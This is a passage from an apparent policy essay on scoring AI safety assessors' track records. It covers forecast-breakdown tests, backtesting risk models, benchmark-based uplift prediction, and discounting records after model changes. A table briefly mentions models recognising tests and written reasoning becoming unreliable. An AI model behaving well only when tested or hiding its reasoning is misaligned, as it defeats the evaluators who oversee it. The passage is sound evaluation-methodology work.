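where *n* is the number of new forecasts and *σ* measures how much the surprise losses vary, with an adjustment for uncertainty in the old average. If forecasts are no worse than before, *t* exceeds 1.64 only about 5% of the time. Giacomini and Rossi found a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation based on its relationship with unemployment.

An assessor's earlier calls can serve as the old data. Suppose the error rate was 10% on earlier models and rises to 30% on new ones. Scoring each wrong call 1 and each right call 0 gives an average surprise loss of about 0.2 and a *σ* of about 0.46. The test then needs about 15 new calls for an even chance of detecting the change and about 33 for an 80% chance. An assessor who makes one safety call on each of four new models a year would need about eight years to reach 33.

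The real delay would be longer, because outcomes can take months to emerge and the old error rate is itself uncertain. Anyone who repeats the test after every call also needs a threshold higher than 1.64 to avoid false alarms. Smaller predictions would shorten the delay, though predictions about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. Even a clear rise in errors wouldn't show whether the assessor had become worse or the models harder to judge. Comparing the assessor with others on the same models would help show which had happened.

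Giacomini and Rossi also tried to predict breakdowns by relating surprise losses to information available beforehand. They linked the failure of the inflation forecasts to changes in inflation volatility and central bank policy. With enough scored calls, one could similarly test whether assessors' errors grow after large jumps in capability or when models get new tools. This would give some warning before the next release.

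Backtesting applies the same idea to risk models, which estimate the chance and size of a harm. For example, an insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that AI risk models lack such records because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented.

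They suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For instance, a randomised trial can check a model's estimate of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. The comparison has to come before anyone uses the trial's results to update the model, or the model will appear to have predicted data it already contained. Analysts can also vary uncertain inputs to see which ones affect the result. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input does little harm, but that doesn't show that the whole model is right.

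Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models. They generally thought that a fixed schedule alone wasn't enough and that new evidence should also trigger updates, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. To make such updates possible, Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the analysts are in it.

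### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmarks

Trials with people are slow, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using old trials to decide when a new model needs another one. It measures harmful uplift, *U*, by dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only ordinary tools, such as web search. A *U* of 2 means that people perform twice as well with the model.

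Their method would fit a formula to earlier models' results,

*U* ≈ *b*₁*B*₁ + *b*₂*B*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*B*ₙ,

where each *B* is a benchmark score and each *b* is the weight that best matches past trials. For a new minor version, the developer would run the benchmarks and calculate the expected uplift. It would repeat the human trial if the result crossed a preset threshold, and otherwise only as a spot check.

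A trigger based on predicted uplift is better targeted than a compute trigger because uplift is close to the harm itself. The assessor here is the formula that makes the prediction, and each new trial adds a tested prediction to its record. But there are too few trials to fit the formula well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of public results, and only five include an uplift ratio. For the task of reconstructing a virus, Anthropic reported ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A formula with three benchmarks could match these three results exactly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology.

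The trials are also noisy. The system card for Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a bioweapon, but a later trial of the same model gave 1.5. Some other trials had only eight or ten people in each group. The highest ratio in the list is 2.5, while Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Predicting a crossing at that level would mean extrapolating the formula to twice the highest ratio observed so far.

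The spot checks are therefore essential. If developers ran trials only after a high prediction, they would never discover that a low one was wrong. Running trials on a random sample of low-scoring models would let them find such errors. The restriction to minor versions is also sensible, since a new training method could raise benchmark scores without raising uplift, or the reverse.

### Voiding a record or discounting it

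Once a change looks important, one option is to void the record, giving earlier judgments no weight. This is simple and avoids arguments over how much to discount them. But it also erases the failures, so a poor assessor benefits from every new generation. Assessors also have a reason to call a large change small if admitting its size would void their entire record, much as Boeing had a reason to stress similarity.

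A record can be discounted gradually as errors accumulate. Under rules that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, issued in 1996, a bank estimated the trading loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. Up to four larger losses in 250 days carried no penalty. Five to nine raised the bank's capital requirement in steps, and ten or more raised it by a third and led supervisors to presume the model was faulty. The safety margin in the EU Code could similarly grow with the number of errors, though AI assessors don't get 250 scored outcomes a year.

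A sensible compromise is to discount an assessor's record topic by topic and discard only the judgments whose basis no longer holds. The table lists suggested ways to do this for some common changes.

| Change | Calls to void | Calls that still count, at a discount |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests much more often | "Safe" calls based on good behaviour in tests | Calls based on monitoring real use |
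| The model solves nearly every task in a test | "It can't do this" calls based on that test | Calls based on harder tasks |
| Written reasoning becomes unreliable | Calls based on reading it | Calls based on actions and their results |
| A chat model becomes an agent | Calls that relied on a person deciding what to do with the output | Calls about what the model knows |

Voiding a record should remove the support that old successes gave but keep the old mistakes as evidence. A team that missed a hidden fault in a weak model has no reason to expect to find a similar fault in a stronger one unless it has changed its methods.

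The choice between voiding old results and discounting them matters most before new results arrive. An auditor who can get new results before the release, as with planted faults, loses almost nothing by voiding the old ones. Forecasts that take years to resolve are harder to replace, so discounting the old ones makes more sense.

### When the assessor changes

Sometimes the assessor has changed even though the models are similar. An evaluation team may keep its name after the person who was best at reading transcripts has left. Written procedures may not preserve that person's skill, because experts often can't say which cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe this in neonatal nurses. If the team records who made each call and how, it can separate out the calls made by people who are still there. New staff can also judge old, unpublished cases without seeing the answers.

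A change in working conditions can matter as much as a change in staff. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, along with adequate access and computing power. If a team built its record under those conditions but has only a week to test the next model, the record only weakly supports its conclusion about that model.

AI judges are easier to compare if the team keeps the old one and runs both on the same cases. Otherwise, a change of judge can look like a change in the model. Suppose the true rate of misbehaviour stays at 40 per 100,000 replies. If the old judge detects half of it and the new one detects three-quarters, the measured rate rises from 20 to 30. A prediction of 20 made with the old judge would then look too low by a factor of 1.5.

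The team therefore needs to know which version of the judge it used. According to the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comparisons between models refer to a single version of each. The same practice would help with judges, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Old cases are also an imperfect test of a new judge, since it may have seen them in training.

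If the new judge comes from the same family as the model it assesses, the two may share blind spots. Jackson and colleagues raise this concern about using AI systems instead of experts to estimate risks, because those systems are built in the same way as the ones they assess. Agreement between the old and new judges on old cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Renewing the record

Assessors can renew a record by committing to predictions before each release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Each prediction should include a number or probability, the version of the model and test, how hard testers will try to draw out the ability, and who will score the result and when. It should also include the naive baseline's answer, so that nobody can choose a weaker baseline later. Predictions of change are the most useful, because when little changes, an assessor who just repeats the last result can look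 as accurate as a skilled one.

Developers that sign the EU Code already have to write down some of the necessary material. Each must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and can give the estimate as a probability distribution. Before each release, it must also describe how its future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and list foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the current model would no longer hold. The AI Office receives all of this and could score it, but the Code doesn't require anyone to do so.

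Anthropic has committed to discuss in its risk reports whether its earlier decisions to use certain models inside the company still look reasonable in light of new information. It has also promised to grade its progress on its safety goals in public. Scoring its earlier risk estimates would test its assessors more directly, but it has not promised to do that.

Some predictions are too sensitive to publish, such as how much a model would help someone make a weapon. For human trials, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. The institutes could hold assessors' predictions in the same register and publish only the scores. They should score each set of predictions more than once, perhaps after three months and again after a year, because incidents can come to light late,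 as OpenAI's did.
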